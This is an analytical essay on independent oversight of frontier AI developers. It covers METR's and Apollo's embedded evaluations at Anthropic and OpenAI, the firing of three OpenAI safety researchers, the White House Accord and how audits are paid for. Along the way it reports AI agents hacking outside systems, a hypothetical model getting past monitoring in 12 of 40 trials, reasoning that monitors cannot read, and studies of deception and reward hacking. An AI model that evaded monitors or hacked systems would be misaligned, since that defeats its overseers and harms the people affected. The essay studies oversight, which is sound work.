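METR also says its reliance on working relationships with developers affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. Dropping indefensible claims is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to excuse because customers choosing between developers would want them.

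METR's *Featured Research* page states that the organisation accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. A reader of METR's post commented that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true in May, but less so after the summer's incidents, when developers needed somebody credible to vouch for them.

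### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started.

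METR already knew Anthropic well from reviewing several of its risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. That is good access, but a reviewer who relies on written questions has to know what to ask, and may miss a problem that someone working inside the company could come across by chance.

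Reuters reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can dispute those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

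Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, whereas UA.News says that Anthropic may remove them from METR's reports. If Reuters is right, METR's conclusions rest on an incomplete view of the company. Removing the material from reports would be much less serious, because METR could still take it into account and only its readers would miss out.

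Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades, while six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have the six than none. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped it would become standard.

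Krell is right about the workload, which matters most if the six people find nothing, because the value of that result depends on how much they examined. Bank examiners also have the authority of a regulator, whereas METR came in at Anthropic's invitation and cannot order it to change anything.

### SecureBio and Faculty

Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. Those in the third have similar publication rights, along with access like an employee's.

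SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Starting small with a new partner makes some sense, but it means SecureBio must decide how critical to be while knowing that Anthropic will decide whether to move it up a tier.

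Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, before METR. Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as Anthropic intends. In early October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

Faculty has a conflict of interest that METR does not. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work and also does business with Faculty's parent company, Accenture, which helps large companies adopt AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to those customers, so a report that made Claude look unsafe would make one of Accenture's own products harder to sell.

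Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet these criteria, since it is far too large to depend on any one AI developer. If so, the criteria are too loose, because a firm can have a strong reason to want a favourable result without depending on the developer. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Faculty's staff may well be scrupulous, but readers of a favourable report would still have to wonder whether the firm's interests had influenced it.

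### The argument over editorial control

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, ten days before Anthropic's announcement, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Amodei had promised the opposite, and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". By 8 October, one of Reuters' sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

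Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. So the sources seem to have been at least partly right. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

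Besides keeping dangerous details from criminals, the developers want to protect commercial information, such as how much computing power they have. Both may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations. They also worry that an evaluator could take what it learns to a competitor. The parties therefore discussed having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

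The first of these measures would do real damage, because an engineer who thinks the monitoring is inadequate is less likely to say so to an outsider while a colleague takes notes. The second is reasonable, though it would make companies harder to compare and further stretch a small supply of qualified people.

Some of a developer's secrets are facts an evaluator needs. Suppose a developer made a model more capable by letting it do part of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. The technique would be a valuable secret, but also one of the most important facts about the model's risks, because the company's monitors could no longer follow what the model was planning. A person who had dealt with the developers told Reuters that such cases lead to arguments and redactions.

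The evaluators had stated their minimum conditions in September, in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report on Anthropic "will openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work.

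Anthropic's top tier comes fairly close to these demands on paper, but the company still decides whether the evaluator can come back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face breach, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

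### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. It didn't say what he had disclosed or when, and it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its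 intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it had never fired anyone for that. It would not give details, because it generally keeps employment matters private. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal story whose sources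 said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to evaluators might share more than the rules allow, and a company annoyed by his public criticism might enforce those rules more strictly than usual. Outsiders cannot tell how far each account is true without knowing what information the researchers shared, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason for not disclosing it.

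The effect on future evaluations doesn't depend much on who is right. OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and that at least two of them say OpenAI cited their contacts with outside evaluators. They don't know which conversations OpenAI considered unacceptable. A cautious employee would tell evaluators less, even about things OpenAI would have been willing to share. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear rule about what staff may discuss.

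The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and five weeks later it announced them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate agreement, and the terms vary a lot.

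Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people who use and train them, has the largest of the assignments with a published length. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 months of work in total, while the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had 18 days between them. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
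- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined third-party assessments as tests that confirm, or provide additional evidence for, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Apollo's assignment follows that pattern. It allows Apollo to prove OpenAI wrong, since a single clear case of attempted subversion would refute the third claim, but it does not cover problems outside the four claims.

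For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and training checkpoints, some of them unreleased, along with relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of behaviour that the monitors flagged. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

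METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many tasks and learns from the scores it receives. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can study what the model did at different stages. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and, thezvi notes, had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, wider study of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

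Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. The aim, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is to find out how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. This is useful to check because OpenAI relies on such tests when it says a model is safe. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include studying how test results affect decisions to release a model.

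Goodfire's assignment may make OpenAI safer, but it hardly counts as independent third-party evaluation. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. According to thezvi, The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right.

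### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements do not fulfil that promise.

The clearest evidence is the assessors' limited contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read any messages would struggle to do the job. Von Arx adds that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, which matters most when the company has also chosen the topic.

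The agreements are also short and narrow. Balesni understood Altman to have promised continuing access, and says that in his last week at OpenAI he heard outside auditors haggling over small improvements in what they could see. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo might find some of these incidents when it examines internal use, but no assessor is responsible for verifying the total.

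OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how deep it should go. According to thezvi, the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

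The lack of standards is a weaker excuse for OpenAI because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. Still, OpenAI let all four in voluntarily, and three of them are doing work that could embarrass it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the agreements whom thezvi quotes, accepts that they are reasonable collaborations and a good first step if OpenAI widens them later.

### One bad finding under each contract

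An example best shows how these contracts differ. Suppose an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model got past the company's monitoring in 12 of 40 trials, and works out which trick the model used. An engineer also mentions over lunch that his team has known about the gap for two months.

The company has a different claim to secrecy over each of these three pieces of information. The trick could help an attacker or reveal how the model works, so there is a good case for removing it. A competitor would learn very little from the figure of 12 in 40, though a customer would learn a lot. The two-month delay is not a trade secret, but it is probably the most embarrassing of the three.

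| Contract | Who can publish | What the company can remove | What readers would probably learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | METR | Its own non-public information, or its name; it could also leave | That monitoring had gaps, perhaps at an unnamed company |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR, without approval | Material in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | The failure rate and the delay, with a note if the trick is missing |
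| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator, without approval | Confidential material, with the same right to dispute | The failure rate, and the delay if the evaluator had heard of it |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | The evaluator, if Anthropic approves | Anything, by refusing approval | Whatever Anthropic accepts, possibly nothing |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | That monitoring failed, perhaps without the figures |
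| OpenAI with METR | METR, under OpenAI's stated practice | Confidential information | That monitoring failed, if it happened in the chosen training run |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Transluce, but not on internal-only models | Results on internal-only models | Nothing about this model |

Goodfire would report the finding to OpenAI's researchers, who could fix the monitor quickly, and Goodfire might publish something about it later. Anthropic has the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to working with it. This presumably includes Faculty, so if Anthropic objected, a reader would learn as little from Faculty as from SecureBio.

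Apollo's contract has an unusual rule for remarks like the engineer's. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, a statement confirming it. There is a fair reason for this, since the engineer might be mistaken or might have misunderstood the question, and a published report would present his remark as fact. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence it is otherwise least able to control.

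If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. What readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the remarks Apollo asks about are damaging. If OpenAI refuses to attest to 90% of the damaging remarks and 10% of the harmless ones, a refused remark has a 90% chance of being damaging. If its lawyers refuse 90% of all requests regardless of content, that chance is 50%, the same as before the refusal, so readers learn nothing from it. OpenAI could therefore make its refusals less informative by being cautious about every remark, without suppressing any particular finding. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

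Redactions raise a similar problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. In the example, OpenAI could argue that attackers would learn from the failure rate how good its monitoring is. Apollo would then publish its conclusion that the monitoring was unreliable and explain that the supporting figures were missing. Readers would learn something important only if they trusted Apollo, because they couldn't check the conclusion themselves. METR has a stronger position at Anthropic because it can say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, which would embarrass a company that has boasted about its openness.

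None of these contracts lets an evaluator stop a model's release or order a repair. If a company ignored a finding, the evaluator could put pressure on it only by publishing what the contract allowed.

### Reports still to come

In late November, embedded evaluation was still too new for the public to judge it by its results. But Boise State Public Radio credits outside evaluators with raising awareness of AI's risks, and mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up developing its models. That report alarmed people who fear that AI companies will soon be able to fully automate building more powerful models.

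METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. If OpenAI's assessors started when the company announced them, Transluce would finish around the end of 2026 and Apollo in March 2027. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, and that list is a good place for readers to start.

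## The White House Accord and the question of who pays the auditor

When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it linked them to a promise it had made at the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which each company promised, among other things, to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

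Business Standard lists the signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, which mainly supplies the chips the other companies use. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

### Four layers of control

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to do four things.

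1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the monitoring works.
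4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

OpenAI's tests in July show how the layers should work together. The company had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning, but did not run them on the tests that led to the breach of Hugging Face. Under the accord, the internal team should notice this gap, and if it doesn't, the external auditor should. If managers decide that closing the gap would take too long, the board committee should hear about it from someone other than those managers.

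The third layer's wording is weak because the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Accountants distinguish between a control's design (whether it would catch the problem if it worked) and its operation (whether it works), and the accord covers only operation. If a company decided to monitor only the agents that its customers use, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended, even if the company ran thousands of unmonitored agents on its own network.

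### What the accord leaves open

The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties, certification process or supervising agency. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and agreed some dates. The White House announced them in a statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

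| Question | Accord of 29 September | After the meeting of 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| What standard must the controls meet? | None yet; the companies will meet regularly to develop standards | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Who is qualified to audit? | Not stated | Nothing announced |
| What can the auditor see? | Not stated | Nothing announced |
| Who can read the findings? | The board committee; no duty to publish | Nothing announced |
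| When must it happen? | No dates | Internal team and external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Who supervises? | Each company's board | The board committee "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |
| What happens after a breach? | No penalty | Nothing announced |

Under these dates, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor who arrives early might help write the standards and then judge the company against them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about a similar case, in which a firm helps design a company's controls and then gives an opinion on them. The problem is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

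No one outside the companies clearly has the job of checking whether they keep their promises. Five days after the signing, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that its purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in the technology. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also helps lead it. The force can hold meetings and set dates, as it did in December, but because its main task is to keep America ahead, it has little reason to publicise an American company's failed audit. The Tribune's *Trump, tech giants sign self-policing AI pledge* reported that Trump had also considered a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

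The lack of a rule on publication matters most for public trust. The accord expresses confidence that the four layers will reassure each company, its customers and the public. But if a company keeps the auditor's report to itself, the public will again depend on the company's own description of the result, which outside auditing was supposed to end.

### What each company has done since

Anthropic has done the most, by bringing in METR, SecureBio and Faculty. OpenAI has its four assessors.

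The accord probably deserves little credit for this. On 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, Amodei and Altman both promised to host embedded evaluators. Companies can also interpret the third layer loosely, as the OpenAI agreements show. The accord allows an auditor "or evaluator", so four narrow assessments can count towards that layer.

The other four companies are a better test of whether the accord changes anything. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now represents xAI, among those at the December meeting, but does not name an auditor for any of them. Google let the UK AI Security Institute test Gemini 4 Argon in October, but that was a test of the model, not of Google's controls. Google and Meta took part in METR's assessment of four companies, but that was in early 2026. xAI has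 had an agreement with CAISI since May, but it too is for testing models. Since September, the clearest public steps by Meta, Nvidia and xAI have been attending the December meeting and agreeing to the new dates.

### A public promise without a penalty

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). There are decent reasons to agree with him. Six rival executives signed the same page in front of cameras, so journalists, customers and employees can now quote that public promise back to each of them. Breaking it might also have legal consequences, because American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could be breaking that law, though a vague, unpublished commitment would be much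 harder to enforce.

Board responsibility could also change behaviour. The National Law Review observes that a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model quickly even when tests have found unresolved risks. A manager whose bonus depends on the release might not pass on an engineer's warning. If the same warning has to reach independent directors in writing, they can't later claim that nobody told them.

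The accord's vagueness is partly deliberate, which is also defensible, because a law that specified exactly how to monitor an AI agent in 2026 would probably be out of date by 2027. A duty to have effective controls and let somebody test them would last longer. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have already hired auditors and set up committees would find it harder to tell Congress that they can't comply with such a law.

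The case against the accord is stronger, because a company with a lot to hide has the least reason to keep a promise it can break without penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. If the accord delays a binding law by a few years, the harm from that delay could outweigh its modest benefits. Even people on the signatories' side disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

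Basu also mentions a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people doing roughly what the accord's second layer describes, and their warnings did not prevent the hacking. The accord therefore has to rely mainly on the outside auditor and the board committee, and it lets each company choose and pay the auditor.

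### Why payment matters

An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the client. An auditor that hides the problem may lose its reputation if somebody finds out. Call the future income from the client F and the added chance of losing it after a bad report q. Call the loss from an exposed false report L and the chance of exposure r. A purely self-interested auditor will report the problem only if

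r × L > q × F

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client is worth $5 million in future fees and that an unfavorable report adds a 50% chance of losing it. Honesty costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $20 million, lying costs only $1 million on average, so the auditor is better off financially by lying. Most auditors care about more than money, but the same pressure affects honest people when they decide whether a finding is serious enough to mention.

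A company can also get a favourable report without anyone lying. Suppose five honest auditors each have an independent 60% chance of judging a borderline company unsafe. The chance that at least one of them would judge it safe is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A company that can find out in advance how each auditor thinks will probably find one that approves of it.

The auditor's calculation changes if someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor, which lowers q towards zero, or if someone rechecks the auditor's work, which raises r. In the example, a 20% chance of exposure would raise the expected cost of a false report to $4 million, and the auditor would be better off reporting honestly even if the company still chose it.

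### The experiment in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried both remedies together in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment. Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit environmental audits to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

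The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Soon after the audits, independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants, in what are called back-checks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

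Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine solids in smoke. Back-checks found that about 59% did.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

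The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they could not show how much each contributed. Adopting only central payment might not produce the 80% figure.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment should be easy to copy, since a fund can pay an AI evaluator just as well as a pollution auditor. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they specialise. A biosecurity group such as SecureBio cannot replace a team that looks for deceptive reasoning. If four organisations are qualified for a job and two already do other business with the developer, only two are left, and the developer can try to stay on good terms with both.

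Back-checks are the hardest safeguard to apply to AI testing. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. If a second evaluator had reported 70 hours, that would not have shown that the first had lied or even made a mistake. An auditor who wants to please a client can therefore choose a lenient method and defend it as professional judgement.

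Some of an AI audit, though, consists of facts that another person could recheck. A second team could count how many agents ran without monitoring last month, confirm that a repair happened on the stated date, or rerun a test on the same saved version of a model. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach did something similar when they checked how complete OpenAI's records were. A checker could also plant a fault, for example by secretly switching off a monitor, and see whether the auditor reported it. Auditors should separate these facts from their conclusions about risk, so that others can back-check at least the facts.

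The Gujarat researchers also studied hundreds of plants, which made the cluster of readings below the limit easy to see. With six companies and a new set of models every few months, a similar pattern would not stand out, and a lenient auditor could go unnoticed for years.

The fall in pollution also depended on Gujarat's regulator, which received the audit reports and could punish plants, in serious cases by ordering them to close. More honest audits therefore gave plants a reason to clean up. The accord has no such arrangement. Its audits go to a committee of the company's own board, so honest ones might provide better information without making models safer.

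### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the signing, is the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. It recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, assign them to audits and pay them with fees collected from developers. Developers would have no say in which auditor they were assigned.

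This would address both an auditor's risk of losing a client and a company's search for a lenient auditor. It would also go further than American financial auditing, where an independent board oversees auditors but companies still choose and pay them. Steady funding could also attract new organisations and help ease the shortage of evaluators, though training people for this specialised work takes years.

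The fees would be opt-in, however, which is a serious weakness. In Gujarat, the plants could not choose which system they belonged to. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse and hire its own auditor, as the accord allows. Large customers and insurers could discourage this by refusing to deal with companies that stayed out. Consumers probably wouldn't do the same, since the participants in Pfeuffer's experiment did not treat a missing trust label as a bad sign.

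A federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and cites this as a reason for Congress to act and for private auditors to do the testing. But even with private auditors, an official could protect a favoured company by assigning it a weak auditor or withdrawing a strict one's accreditation. Assigning auditors at random from a public list would make the first much harder, and publishing the reasons for each withdrawal would help with the second.

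### Shared funds, donors and evaluators who refuse payment

Developers could pay into a shared fund without any federal body. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research in 2023, so the companies know how to set one up. A shared fund protects an auditor who criticises one developer, because the others keep paying. It offers less protection to one who criticises them all, since they could agree to contribute less the next year. Fixing contributions several years in advance would reduce that risk.

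Evaluators funded by donations don't have to take money from developers. Donations are better suited to supporting a few expert teams than routine audits of every developer, and donors have interests too. A foundation may own shares in an AI company, or it may have argued for years that AI is dangerous and hope for a report that agrees. An evaluator can deal with much of this by publishing who its donors are and what they own.

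METR accepts no payment from developers for its assessments, which removes fees from F in the formula above, but F also includes anything else an evaluator would lose by falling out with a developer. METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records, and losing that access would be about as bad for it as losing a paying client would be for a commercial auditor. Refusing payment still gives METR an advantage over Faculty, whose parent company, Accenture, has a business partnership with Anthropic. But an evaluator will not be fully independent while a developer can decide whether to invite it back.

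| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | Usually the developer | Nobody |
| Accreditation alone | The developer | The developer | The accrediting body, from time to time |
| Shared industry fund | Depends on the fund's rules | Developers together | Nobody, unless the fund pays for it |
| Evaluator that refuses payment | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors | Nobody, as a rule |
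| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through the clearinghouse | Government overseers |
| New system in Gujarat | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers |

### Accreditation and assurance levels

Accreditation means a recognised body has examined an auditor and found it competent and independent. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and outside review of auditors' quality. She points to a new offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The offering combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

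This would exclude firms that know nothing about AI, which matters when six companies are looking for auditors by the end of December. It would do less about competent auditors who have a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's regulator certified environmental auditors before the experiment began, yet those auditors still passed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit. Badly designed accreditation could make matters worse by favouring firms with decades of experience in audit paperwork over small technical groups that can tell when a model is cheating. Desai says an assessment needs both kinds of expertise, so an accrediting body should probably approve teams for particular tasks instead of certifying firms to audit AI in general.

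Competence and honesty also matter less if the auditor sees very little. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, promotes the four assurance levels from *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels range from largely trusting the company's information to ruling out serious deception, and each higher level requires more time, access and independent checking.

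The assurance levels help with the accord's most basic problem, though they don't show whether an auditor was biased. Two companies could both announce an "independent audit" when one auditor had spent a week reading documents and the other had spent months inside the company. If each company had to state its assurance level, customers could tell the two audits apart. They would also know that a clean report at the first level doesn't rule out deception, no matter who paid for it.

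The levels depend on honest labelling, so someone other than the developer and its auditor should confirm them. A clearinghouse could do this. A level would be easier to recheck than a verdict on a model's safety because the terms of access are written down.

The companies could fix part of the payment problem before any of these bodies exist. American law already makes an independent board committee responsible for hiring and paying the auditor of a listed company's accounts, whereas the accord's committee only has to receive the auditor's reports. Each signatory could let that committee choose the auditor, agree a fee for three years and give up the right to cancel the contract because of an unfavourable finding. The managers responsible for releasing a model could then no longer dismiss its auditor, although the auditor might still want the contract renewed, and independent directors are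 not always fully independent.

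## Laws on independent audits: Illinois, California and the European Union

A company that signed the White House Accord can dismiss its auditor, or never hire one, without penalty. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have outside audits from 2028 under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, lists Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. Illinois was the first to require outside audits.

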